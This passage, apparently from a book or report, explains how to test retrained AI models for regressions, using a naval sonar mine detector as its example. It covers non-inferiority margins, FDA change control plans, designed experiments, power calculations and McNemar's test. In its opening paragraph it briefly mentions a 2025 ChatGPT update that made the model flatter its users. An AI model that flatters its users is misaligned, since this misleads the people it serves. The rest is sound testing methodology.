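The operators first decide which errors matter most. A detector can miss an object or raise a false alarm. Sailors can reject false alarms but may never learn of a miss, so the operators give priority to misses. All 200 passes contain a planted object, which suits that priority, but to set a proper limit on false alarms too, the unit would need recordings of seabed known to be clear. A nurse checking an alarm that already sounds too often might well give priority to false alarms instead. Testers can easily leave out an error that nobody has thought of, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

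The receiver next sets the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in performance it will tolerate. The margin must be above zero because no finite number of passes can prove that there has been no drop. For the sonar detector, the unit sets the margin at 5 percentage points. The old version finds 90% of objects, so the new version's true detection rate must be at least 85%. A score of 86% on 200 passes is not enough to show this, since a detector with a true rate below 85% could easily score that high.

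A five-point allowance lets detection fall by about a twentieth, but it lets misses rise by half, from 10 in 100 to 15. The unit may be able to accept that if divers or a second sonar will search the same lane afterwards, but it may not if a ship will follow directly. The operators can describe these consequences, but the commander carries the risk and should sign off on the allowance.

The margin also needs a fixed starting point. If the unit compares each update only with the one before, ten updates that each lose 4 points would take the detector from 90% to 50% without ever exceeding the margin. The operators therefore write down a floor of 85% that applies to all later versions unless the commander raises it.

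A detector can stay within the margin for average performance and still fail completely under some conditions. If all 72 combinations of conditions are equally common, a detector that drops from 90% to zero in three of them loses only 3.75 points overall. The unit therefore needs some protection for the cases where failure would be unacceptable. Xie and colleagues suggest that a set of cases for measuring regression can be a collection of critical uses. For their set, the operators choose four recordings in which the old version finds the object.

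| Must-pass case | Why the operators chose it |
|---|---|
| Cylinder on sand, near, calm sea | Crews trust the detector here and rarely check |
| Sphere on mud, near, calm sea | The likeliest threat in the unit's home port |
| Cylinder on sand, middle range, rough sea | Common conditions on the main shipping lane |
| Wedge on rock, near, calm sea | An earlier version missed one in an exercise |

If the new version misses any of the four, the unit keeps the old one until the developer finds and fixes the cause. The four recordings stay hidden from the developer, like the other test cases.

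The list has to stay short. Suppose a harmless retraining has a 1% chance of flipping any given case, independently of the others. The unit would then wrongly reject about 4% of good updates with four cases, and about 39% with 50. But a short list gives only limited assurance. Although one recording per case can reveal a failure, finding one cylinder on sand is weak evidence that the model will find the next. The operators' experience is probably most valuable in choosing the cases, because a developer is unlikely to know which conditions crews have stopped double-checking.

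The last choice is how much improvement elsewhere can make up for a regression. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) assigns a penalty to each negative flip and a benefit to each positive one, and replaces an old prediction only if the odds that the new one is right exceed the ratio of penalty to benefit. The same ratio can be applied to totals. The example has 12 positive flips and eight negative ones, so the update is a net gain as long as the penalty for a negative flip is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a positive one. At a ratio of 2, the eight negative flips outweigh the 12 positive ones.

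The ratio may not need to be above 1 for mines, since a mine does the same damage whichever version missed it. A higher ratio makes sense where crews have been compensating for the old version's weaknesses and don't yet know the new one's, as with the operator who searched the rock herself. For simplicity, the six operators count gains and losses equally towards the 5-point margin, but no gain can make up for a missed must-pass case. They also agree to count only conditions in which the unit expects to work, so that a large improvement on rock can't justify losses on sand for a crew that works only in a sandy bay.

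### Medical devices and plans made in advance

American medical regulation already has a system of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change to a device ordinarily requires another submission. This is awkward for manufacturers who want to keep improving their AI software, so they can include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without applying again each time.

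The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, give the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) discusses the previous version, under which the methods had to cover data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, with acceptance criteria set in advance.

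For example, a company whose software marks suspicious spots on lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could specify the test set, a minimum detection rate and a maximum number of false alarms. The FDA would judge those limits before the retrained model existed, when neither side knew which of them it would meet.

The guidance is not binding, but the arrangement has a basis in statute. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA explained that section 515C, which applies to every type of device, removes the need for a supplemental application when a change is consistent with an authorised plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use. According to Healthcare Dive, FDA has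 authorised plans through all three of its main review routes, so manufacturers do use them.

The six operators could borrow this order of events: agree the criteria, build the update, test it, and accept the consequence already written down. But in the system they would be borrowing from, the manufacturer does the testing and the hospital that receives the update has no formal part in it. A clinic with an unusual scanner or unusual patients might see a regression that the manufacturer's test set could not reveal. The plans give such a clinic a starting point. According to King & Spalding, a law firm that analysed the earlier version of the guidance, FDA recommended that public summaries of authorised devices include the planned changes, test methods, acceptance criteria, and how users will be told of a modification. A clinic could try the same criteria on 100 of its own past scans.

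Other countries may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies may adopt such plans. Regulation of generative AI is less settled. In August 2026 FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to evaluate generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Errors in generated text are harder to define than a detector's missed nodule, because two summaries of the same patient's notes can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable. A hospital would have to decide what counts as a wrong summary before it could count flips.

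## Choosing test conditions with design of experiments

Once the operators have agreed what counts as a regression, they have to choose which conditions to test. Changing one condition at a time wastes trials and can miss the worst failures, even though it feels careful. Most people would work this way, starting from a familiar case such as a nearby cylinder on sand in a calm sea. They would try another seabed, then a longer range, then rough water, returning to the familiar case before each new change.

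Design of experiments is a set of statistical methods for choosing test conditions so that the results show how each condition affects performance. Testers deliberately vary the conditions, called factors, and measure a response, which for the sonar detector is whether it finds the planted object. A factor can have named levels, like the four kinds of seabed, or vary along a scale. The Air Force's operational test centre gives the example of an aircraft's altitude on a bombing run, from 5,000 to 25,000 feet (AFOTEC, 2009).

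### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose the new detector's true detection rates are these:

| | Calm sea | Rough sea |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | 95% | 90% |
| Rock | 90% | 45% |

An operator tests sand in a calm sea, then rock in a calm sea, then sand in a rough sea. The rate is 95% in the first test and 90% in the other two, so she expects 85% for rock in a rough sea, but the actual rate there is 45%. Rock and rough water interact, which means the effect of one depends on the level of the other, and she never tested the two together.

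A full factorial design tests every combination of levels, here all four, and gets more information from each pass. Suppose the operator can make 12 passes. If she changes one factor at a time, she makes four passes in each of three conditions and estimates the effect of rough water by comparing four passes with four. If she instead makes three passes in each of the four combinations, she can compare all six rough passes with all six calm ones, then use the same 12 passes to compare rock with sand. She would need 18 passes to compare six with six by changing one factor at a time. With k factors of two levels each, changing one at a time takes (k + 1) / 2 times as many passes as a full factorial design for the same precision, or two and a half times as many with four factors. This saving applies to average effects, and her estimate for rock in rough water still rests on three passes.

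*Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (Warner, 2013) describes US military tests of the SPY-1D naval radar in which testers changed one factor at a time and used 2,880 test points. A retrospective study found that a designed experiment could have served the same purpose with about a tenth of the runs. Part of the reduction came from fitting one statistical model to all the results together, whereas the original testers had repeated each set of conditions 10 to 20 times so that they could interpret each result on its own.

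### Testing a fraction of the combinations

Full factorial designs grow quickly, because each new factor multiplies the number of combinations. Testers therefore often run a carefully chosen part of the full set, called a fractional factorial design. With two seabeds, two ranges and two sea states there are eight combinations, and these four make a balanced half:

| Run | Seabed | Range | Sea state |
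|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sand | Near | Calm |
| 2 | Sand | Far | Rough |
| 3 | Rock | Near | Rough |
| 4 | Rock | Far | Calm |

Every pair of levels appears exactly once, so the operator can still compare sand with rock, near with far, and calm with rough. But suppose the detector has trouble only with rock at close range. It fails in run 3, which also had rough water, and the operator may attribute the failure to the rough water. Her estimate of the effect of sea state compares runs 1 and 4 with runs 2 and 3, and so does her estimate of the interaction between seabed and range. Statisticians call two effects confounded when a test cannot separate them. Larger fractions confound fewer effects, and a designer's main skill is making sure the confounded effects are ones that probably don't matter.

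The savings can be large. Warner reports that planners for a new air-to-ground missile cut 1,080 possible targeting conditions to 68 shots.

Designers also randomise the order of the runs, so that anything that drifts during the test is not mistaken for the effect of a factor. A detector gives the same output for a recording whether it comes first or last, but an operator gets tired and learns. If she reviews every recording with the old version in the morning and the new version in the afternoon, her fatigue could make the new version look worse, and her memory of the recordings could make it look better. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) recommends random or balanced assignment of users to systems for this reason. Half the operators could start with the new version, with no operator seeing the same recording twice.

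Some factors are hard to randomise. Nobody can switch the sea from calm to rough between passes, so a crew planting and recording new objects has to make all of a day's passes in that day's weather. In its guidance page *Design of Experiments*, the Pentagon test director's office (DOT&E) tells planners to note where they have used special designs for such cases. If a crew makes all its calm passes on one day and all its rough passes on another, it has only one calm day and one rough day to compare, however many passes it made.

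### The test director's demands

In 2009, according to Warner, the services' test agencies signed an agreement with the test director's office that endorsed these methods. More specific guidance followed in October 2010. In DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010), J. Michael Gilmore, then the director, listed what he would look for before approving a test plan:

- a goal that concerns the whole mission in a realistic environment
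- numerical measures of success in that mission
- the factors that affect those measures, with good coverage of their levels
- a method for varying the factors across both developmental and operational testing
- confidence and power, meaning how well the test avoids reporting effects that aren't there and how likely it is to detect those that are

Gilmore wanted operators as well as engineers to decide the questions, factors and levels. This gives people who know the task but not the statistics an official but limited part in the design.

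Within three years the test agencies had adopted the vocabulary, but Gilmore was unhappy with how some of them used it. In June 2013 he wrote to the Navy's test force, in DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), that it had sized nearly all of its designs by asking whether average performance would pass a single threshold. He pointed out that an average of 50 percent is meaningless if a system scores zero in one set of conditions and is perfect in another. He also described a guided-rocket test in which every low-altitude run was at short range and every high-altitude run was at long range, so nobody could tell whether altitude or range had affected performance. In other plans, testers intended to record an important condition if it happened to occur, instead of making sure that it did.

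Gilmore also explained in his memo that, contrary to what some believed, adding a factor doesn't always make a test bigger. Full factorial designs do grow with each factor, but other designs can spread the same number of runs over more conditions. Gilmore considered this much more informative than repeating one condition from the requirements document, because crews will use the equipment in conditions that its specification doesn't cover.

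The following month Gilmore sent all the services DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013). He explained that the common calculation of power for the overall average depends on the number of runs but not on the conditions they cover. For the sonar detector, 200 passes over calm sand would get the same power as 200 spread across every seabed. He asked instead for the power to detect the effect of each factor.

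The criticism partly applies to the six operators, whose 5-point margin is a limit on an average. DOT&E accepted a single overall test where equipment has to meet a threshold, as body armour does, so the operators can keep the margin as a rule for rejecting updates, but they can't use it to choose which conditions to include. The best way to compare two systems, according to the July memo, is to put both through the same tests in all conditions. The operators already do this by replaying each recording through both versions. Air Force testers took a similar approach with a software correction meant to stop the Maverick missile failing to lock on to targets in certain conditions. Warner reports that they confirmed the improvement in those conditions and also measured both software versions across a variety of others, where a regression would have appeared.

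The office also dislikes pass/fail measures, because they count a near miss the same as a wild miss. Warner estimates that continuous measures save 30 to 50 percent of test resources, or more. The sonar detector's score is one such measure. A cylinder whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 still counts as found, but the drop is a warning. Lower scores after retraining don't necessarily mean the detector is worse, though, because a new version may score everything lower, including clutter, and work just as well with a lower threshold.

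DOT&E still lists all three memos, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) cancelled the guidebook that contained DOT&E's detailed examples. The manual calls more generally for "science-based test design".

### A guided weapon and 32 conditions

One of those examples, the precision-guided weapon in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, shows how the pieces fit together. The weapon has a new seeker, which picks out the target in an infrared image during the last part of the flight. An aircraft carries the seeker towards a target without releasing the weapon, and the testers measure the distance between the point the seeker aims at and the point it should aim at. For fixed targets on land they chose four factors:

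| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Desert, mountain, urban, coastal |
| Face of the target | Horizontal, vertical |
| Contrast with surroundings | High, low |
| Height of the sun | Below half its peak, above half |

The full factorial has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The aircraft makes three runs at each, or 96 in total. The planners calculated that, at 80 percent confidence, the test would have a better than 95 percent chance of detecting a change of one standard deviation due to any single factor, and a better than 85 percent chance of detecting one due to an interaction between two factors.

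Those figures probably make the test look better than it is. To save flying time, the three runs at each target take place on the same flight, so they share a crew, weather and ground temperature. Three separate flights would reveal more. Most combinations also have only one target. The vertical, low-contrast target on the coast is always the same small building on a pier, so if the seeker does badly there, the cause may be the building rather than the combination of conditions. Fifty sonar passes over the same three cylinders would have the same weakness.

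The testers record humidity but don't control it, and it is high in every coastal and urban run and low in every mountain and desert run. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of humidity from the effect of the difference between those two groups of terrain. This is a milder version of the fault that Gilmore found in the rocket test. The planners probably could not have avoided it, since they can't make a desert humid.

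Tests involving moving ships have more factors, with 640 combinations, and the planners used software to choose 80 runs. The chance of detecting even a large effect of the sun's height fell to 56 percent. The planners accepted this because earlier test phases would supply more data. A unit that has just received a retrained model has no earlier phases to rely on.

### Twelve runs for the sonar detector

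The sonar example has 72 combinations. Software testers often shrink such a list with a pairwise covering design, a set of runs in which every level of each factor meets every level of every other factor at least once. The four seabeds and three object types already form 12 pairs, so no such design can have fewer than 12 runs. Twelve are enough:

| Run | Seabed | Object | Range | Sea state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
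| 1 | Sand | Cylinder | Near | Calm |
| 2 | Sand | Sphere | Middle | Rough |
| 3 | Sand | Wedge | Far | Calm |
| 4 | Mud | Cylinder | Middle | Rough |
| 5 | Mud | Sphere | Far | Calm |
| 6 | Mud | Wedge | Near | Rough |
| 7 | Rock | Cylinder | Far | Rough |
| 8 | Rock | Sphere | Near | Calm |
| 9 | Rock | Wedge | Middle | Calm |
| 10 | Debris | Cylinder | Middle | Calm |
| 11 | Debris | Sphere | Near | Rough |
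| 12 | Debris | Wedge | Far | Rough |

The reader can check any pair. For example, a sphere at long range is in run 5, and debris in a calm sea is in run 10. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied the same idea at Bosch in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They used it for pedestrian detection, which has far too many combinations of clothing, daylight, background and weather to test in full.

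The 12-run table can miss a regression that depends on three conditions together. Seabed, object type and sea state have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and 12 runs can cover at most 12 of them. This table has no cylinder on sand in a rough sea, on any range. If the retrained detector has lost only the ability to detect that combination, the operators could complete all 12 runs and see nothing wrong. The table also omits three of the four must-pass cases, so the operators would have to add them, for a total of 15 runs.

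Testing each pair of conditions once can miss even a fault that depends on only two conditions. If a payroll program crashes whenever an employee is both part-time and paid weekly, one run with that pair will expose the fault. But a detector that always gives the same answer to the same recording can still give different answers to two recordings made under the same named conditions. Suppose detection on sand in rough water has dropped from 90% to 50%. Only run 2 combines sand and rough water, and there is a 50% chance that the detector will find the sphere in that run and the result won't reveal the drop.

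DOT&E's July memo likewise recommends covering designs for finding faults in systems whose outcomes don't vary, and says that in most cases they have too little power to show how performance differs across conditions. The Department of Defense nevertheless lists combinatorial testing, which includes pairwise designs, among the advances its testing of AI systems should draw on. The two positions are compatible if testers use a pairwise design to make sure they cover every pair of conditions, and don't treat 12 runs without a failure as a measurement of performance.

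Replays take almost no effort, so the six operators don't need to limit them so strictly. With 200 recordings, they could cover all 72 combinations two or three times each. That would still give them 50 passes on each seabed and would test every combination of three conditions. The short table is more useful when each run takes a lot of work, for instance when the unit has to plant new objects or put a crew through a full search. The operators can also use the table to check their recordings for gaps. Planting crews tend to go out in fine weather, so the 200 recordings may include no wedge among debris in a rough sea.

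### Representative conditions

A test can cover every combination and still be unlike real work. Defence documents call for "operationally representative" conditions. For cybersecurity tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) says these may include the operators, maintainers, training, written procedures, help desk and other systems that exchange data with the system being tested.

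For the sonar detector, the inputs should be raw recordings from the drones the unit uses, including the blurred ones. The hardware also matters because developers often compress a model to fit a small on-board computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed model can give different answers from the original, and the Department of Defense tells testers to consider this when a model moves to another platform. Operators who replay recordings through the full-size version on a desktop computer may be testing a different model from the one the drones will run.

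Workload and users are harder to reproduce. All 200 passes contain an object, and an operator who knows that will look until she finds it. On a real search she may watch empty seabed for hours. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a set of criteria for outside assessors, notes that real-world testing also examines what users do with the model. It gives its higher ratings to teams that plan such experiments deliberately and base the number of trials on power calculations. A unit could mix in recordings of clear seabed and use ordinary watchkeepers, including some at the end of a shift.

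The remaining requirement, that conditions should occur as often as in real use, conflicts with good test design. If the unit does 70% of its work on sand and 5% among debris, a sample of 200 passes in the same proportions has 140 on sand and only 10 among debris. Ten passes are too few to measure performance well among debris, where the detector is most likely to make mistakes. But if the operators test all four seabeds equally, their overall score won't reflect the mix of seabeds where the unit actually works.

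### Weighting the results

They can have both by testing the conditions equally and then weighting the results. Suppose the 180 objects that the old version finds and the 184 that the new version finds are spread like this:

| Seabed | Passes | Old finds | New finds | Share of the unit's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 50 | 48 | 46 | 70% |
| Mud | 50 | 46 | 46 | 15% |
| Rock | 50 | 44 | 47 | 10% |
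| Debris | 50 | 42 | 45 | 5% |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 184 | 100% |

To weight the results, the operators multiply the detection rate on each seabed by that seabed's share of the work and add up the products:

old: 0.70 × 96% + 0.15 × 92% + 0.10 × 88% + 0.05 × 84% = 94.0%

new: 0.70 × 92% + 0.15 × 92% + 0.10 × 94% + 0.05 × 90% = 92.1%

Detection rises by 2 points in the raw totals but falls by 1.9 points when the results are weighted to match the unit's own waters. The reversal depends on two objects on sand, so it could easily be chance, but it shows why the operators have to fix the weights before they see the results. Otherwise anyone can choose weights that favour the answer they want. The 90% starting rate and the 85% floor assume equal shares, so a unit that prefers weighted figures would need to restate both.

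Weighting reduces precision. Sand dominates the weighted figure but has only 50 passes, so these 200 passes estimate that figure about as precisely as 126 would in a faithful sample. In exchange, the unit has five times as many passes among debris. Weighting also can't help with a condition that has no passes, because there is no result to weight.

It can also be sensible to weight an average by both frequency and military importance, as the National Research Council describes. Mines complicate the weighting further because an enemy chooses where to lay them. If debris hides mines well, an enemy has a reason to lay them there, and the share of mines in debris could be much higher than the share of working hours the unit spends there.

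*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) builds a test method on this idea. Its simplest example is a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both worked correctly, but Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a customer there would see 90.7% accuracy.

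For larger problems, Wiesbrock starts with a structured list of everything the system may encounter in operation, and divides each item into classes, such as short, medium and long railway platforms. There are too many combinations to estimate a probability for each, so the user supplies only the overall frequency of each class and a rough description of how some depend on others, for example that snow falls only in cold weather. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities. Testers can draw random cases from the resulting probability model, or use it to reweight results they already have. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) had earlier proposed a test procedure that does not depend on how the developer trained the model, which suits a receiving unit.

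Wiesbrock objects to pairwise designs because they don't account for how common each condition is. In early experiments, Grube, Massah and colleagues, including Wiesbrock, compared such designs with selection by probability and found that the make-up of the test data significantly changed the results. His objection is fair if testers report the raw score of a pairwise test as the system's accuracy, but weaker if they weight the score, as his own method allows.

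He also recognises that a system can meet its limit on average and still be unacceptable. In one of his examples, a train's detector may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate but still meets the limit on average, because it detects people with light skin far better. He proposes setting the limit for each group separately. The six operators could likewise require a minimum on each seabed, if they have enough passes to check it.

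The railway model is still exploratory, and the probabilities are only as reliable as the data they come from. A naval unit could use its own logs to estimate how often it encounters each type of seabed and sea state, but many civilian testers lack such records.

### Neural networks and unnamed features

Designed experiments save trials by assuming that performance follows a simple pattern. The National Research Council illustrates this with eight missile shots, one at each of four distances with and without an obscurant such as smoke. If testers treat the conditions as unrelated, the estimate for each rests on one shot. If they assume that distance and obscurant have separate effects that add up, the variance of each estimate falls to 62.5% of the original. If they also assume that the miss distance grows linearly with distance to the target, the variance falls to between 27.5% and 47.5%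 of the original, depending on the condition. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumptions, so if they are wrong, the estimates are misleading despite their low variance.

DOT&E's July memo defends such assumptions with the "sparsity of effects" principle, the observation that a few main factors and simple interactions dominate most systems. There is a physical reason to expect this of sensors, since an echo weakens with distance and a rough sea adds noise. Any detector, whether or not it uses a neural network, should therefore do worse at long range and in bad weather, and its performance should mostly decline gradually.

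But the operators want to know how the new version differs from the old one, and the physical argument is much weaker for that question. Both versions receive the same faint echo from the same distant wedge. They differ because their weights changed, and no law of acoustics makes the effect of that change vary smoothly with range. A detector's performance can vary smoothly with every named factor while its regressions are scattered.

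A neural network can also react to features that nobody thought to include as factors. Suppose the developer's new rock images all came from one drone whose sonar was set to a high gain, which makes the picture brighter. The retrained detector might now do worse on darker pictures over any seabed. Gain isn't one of the four factors, so if it varies at random among the 200 recordings, the losses will look like chance. If one low-gain drone recorded all the sand passes, the operators will conclude that the update is bad on sand, and the developer will spend a week fixing the wrong problem. The Department of Defense warns that AI models commonly have "difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on their operating conditions. The problem is probably worse for office chatbots. Testers can vary the length of a document and the kind of question, but a change of wording that no clerk would notice may also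 change the answer.

Wiesbrock proposes dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. He concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that even a rough model of the conditions is better than none. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) proposes using language models to find factors implicit in requirements and design documents. That could help a unit with no designer, although Gilmore criticized the Navy for taking its factors from requirements documents. Operators may know of factors that no document mentions, for example because they have watched a detector fail when fish pass in front of it.

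Designed experiments are still worth using because many regressions are broad. If a developer retrains a model on rock and its performance on sand gets worse, a named factor describes the fault exactly. If detection on sand falls by 20 percentage points, 50 passes over sand will find about ten fewer objects, which operators can notice without understanding neural networks. That the test may miss small faults is also a weak reason to skip an easy way of finding large ones. The design offers no protection against failures that no named factor describes, and those need a different kind of search.

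### The test card and the designer

Warner's report is blunt about who can design a test. Testers normally need a master's degree or doctorate, it advises, to reach the statistical understanding the work requires, and every test agency should have access to at least one expert with an advanced degree in statistics or a related field. None of the six operators is likely to have one. But most of the work in a designed test is not design, and an operator can do it from a card such as this:

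| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 7 |
| Recording | 143 |
| Version | B |
| Mark | Position of any object, or "nothing" |
| Note | Drone number, sonar gain, anything unusual |
| If the recording fails | Use reserve recording 143R and no other |

The card leaves out the seabed and the type of object, because an operator who reads "cylinder" will search for a cylinder. The designer keeps those details in a separate key. The notes line is for conditions that the design doesn't control, so someone can later check whether the losses all came from one drone.

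The last line matters because Warner found well-designed tests whose field conditions differed from the plan, which limited what anyone could conclude. A well-meaning operator who replaces a broken recording of a far wedge with a convenient one of a near cylinder causes the same problem on a small scale.

Operators can also help with the planning that comes before the card. They can propose factors, say which levels occur in practice, estimate how often each occurs, and spot combinations that make no sense. They need a designer to decide which combinations to leave out, identify which effects the reduced design confounds, handle factors like weather that change only from day to day, and calculate how many trials the test needs. An operator who deletes three inconvenient rows from the 12-run table cannot tell on her own what the test no longer covers, although a simple program could list the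 missing pairs.

The designer doesn't have to be there each week. The seabeds, object types and ranges stay the same from one update to the next, so a test agency could prepare one design, with its cards and key, for every unit that uses the detector. Somebody would have to revise the design when a crew reports a failure that the factors don't explain, or when the unit moves to new waters.

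## How many trials it takes to see a drop

A test of an updated model can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the new version is as good as the old one but by chance misses a few more of the test objects, so the unit rejects a good update. A missed regression occurs when the new version is worse but by chance does well on the test, so the unit accepts it. Testers limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they report a drop, but they then miss more regressions unless they also run more trials.

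Power is the probability that a test detects a drop of a given size when the drop is real. Freeman (2014), in *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques*, gives the example of testing a cargo ship's degaussing system, which weakens the ship's magnetic field to protect it from mines. Testers sail the ship past simulated mines with the system on and off, and record how far away the ship is when each mine would explode. The test's power is the probability that they conclude degaussing makes a difference when it does. A power figure means little without the size of the difference. The operators' 200 sonar passes would nearly always reveal a 10-point drop but would usually miss a 2-point one.

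### Separate cases for each version

Suppose the old detector finds 90% of objects and the new one finds 85%, and the operators test each version on its own set of N objects. They want an 80% chance of noticing the drop, and at most a 5% chance of reporting one when the versions are equally good. The 5% level is one-sided because only a drop counts as an alarm.

Both scores depend partly on luck. A yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the difference between the scores has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true difference) of

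√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / N] = √(0.2175 / N)

If the versions are equally good, the new one falls behind by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the operators report a drop only beyond that line. For the result to cross the line 80% of the time, the true drop has to lie another 0.842 standard errors past it. The 5-point drop must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors:

0.05 = 2.487 × √(0.2175 / N), which gives N = 2.487² × 0.2175 / 0.05² ≈ 538

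That is about 540 objects for each version, or 1,080 altogether, and a crew has to plant and log every one.

### The same cases for both versions

The operators can save most of that work with a paired comparison, in which both versions process the same recordings. Give each case a score of 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 if the versions agree. Suppose 8% of cases are negative flips and 3% are positive. The average score is then the drop in detection, 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. The average squared score is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, so the variance is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075, and

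N = 2.487² × 0.1075 / 0.05² ≈ 266

When each object goes through both versions instead of one, about 270 objects are enough. The crew plants a quarter as many objects, and the operators make half as many runs.

The paired test needs fewer cases because the versions share some mistakes. With separate sets, one version may get more half-buried objects than the other, and the operators need extra cases to average out the difference. With a single set, a half-buried object that both versions fail on has no effect on the comparison. If the two versions made unrelated mistakes, 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 22% of cases would flip, and the paired test would also need 540 cases. Only 11% flip here, so it needs half as many.

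The saving can be larger for language models. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers about half the questions correctly, with 10% of its answers flipping after a change. Treating the two scores as independent would make the variance of their difference look five times as large as it is, so a tester could dismiss a real drop as chance.

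The number of cases depends on both the drop and the flip rate. For 80% power at the one-sided 5% level, the approximate numbers are:

| Drop to detect | 7% of cases flip | 11% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 170 | 270 | 490 |
| 2 points | 1,100 | 1,700 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 4,300 | 6,800 | 12,400 |

Halving the size of a drop quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. More flips also make a given drop harder to detect, because gains and losses that cancel out add noise to the average. The operators don't know an update's flip rate before they receive it, but they can estimate it from earlier updates. If 11% of cases flip, their 200 passes have about a 69% chance of revealing a 5-point drop and about a 21% chance of revealing a 2-point drop.

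### McNemar's test

Suppose the operators replay their 200 passes and get this result:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| Old version misses it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

Detection has fallen from 90% to 86%. To judge whether luck could explain this, the operators can use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 166 objects that both versions found and the 14 that both missed, because those cases say nothing about which version is better. That leaves 20 flips. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is

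(38,760 + 15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.058

where each number in the brackets counts the ways of getting 14 heads, 15 heads, and so on up to 20. This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the update has done no harm overall. It is slightly above 0.05, so the test doesn't report a regression.

One more object could have changed that, since 15 negative flips and six positive ones give a p-value of 0.039. A common approximation, which replaces the coin-toss calculation with a bell curve, gives 0.037 for the actual 14 and six. The exact calculation is better with so few flips, but an officer could quote whichever figure suits their opinion of the update. The operators should therefore name their test on the dated page that holds their other criteria.

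They also want to know how large the true drop might be. Using the flip rate as the variance, the standard error is √(0.10 / 200), or 2.24 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is

4 + 1.645 × 2.24 ≈ 7.7 points

The unit set its non-inferiority margin at 5 points before the test. The result is compatible with a true drop of 7 points, which exceeds the margin, and with a true drop of 1 point, which doesn't. The test therefore hasn't established whether there was a regression.

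### Why "no significant difference" isn't a pass

A test can find "no significant difference" because it is too small, but a commander who reads that phrase in the operators' report may well take it to mean that the new version is as good as the old one. If only four cases flip and all four are negative, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. McNemar's test therefore cannot detect a regression with fewer than five flips, however bad they are. At a 10% flip rate, 40 passes produce about four flips. If "no significant difference" were enough for acceptance, a developer who wanted an update accepted would benefit from asking for a short test.

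A non-inferiority test creates an incentive to run more trials, because the new version passes only if the upper bound on its drop is below the margin, and running fewer trials raises that bound. With 200 trials and 20 flips, the new version can pass with at most two more negative flips than positive ones. For example, 11 negative and 9 positive flips give an upper bound of 4.7 points, which passes, while 12 negative and 8 positive give 5.7 points, which fails.

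This rule can reject acceptable versions. With 20 flips, a new version exactly as good as the old one would be accepted only about three-quarters of the time. One that is truly 2 points worse, which the unit has said it can tolerate, would need nearly 700 passes for an 80% chance of being accepted. If the operators kept seeing a 4-point drop and a 10% flip rate, the bound wouldn't fall below 5 points until they had made about 2,700 passes. By then they would also have very strong evidence that the drop was real, but a real drop can still be small enough to accept.

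*AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts these methods to AI agents, counts a drop as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and larger than a set size. The size requirement is sensible for raising an alarm, because in a very large test even a trivial loss can be statistically significant. But the rule would be a poor one for accepting updates, because a worse model can pass just because too few trials were run.

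### Degraded language models

In February 2026, Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used an exact one-sided McNemar test to check whether language models got worse when compressed to make them cheaper to run. They ran each original model and its compressed versions on the same six sets of questions, 25,282 in total, or 20,282 for the largest model.

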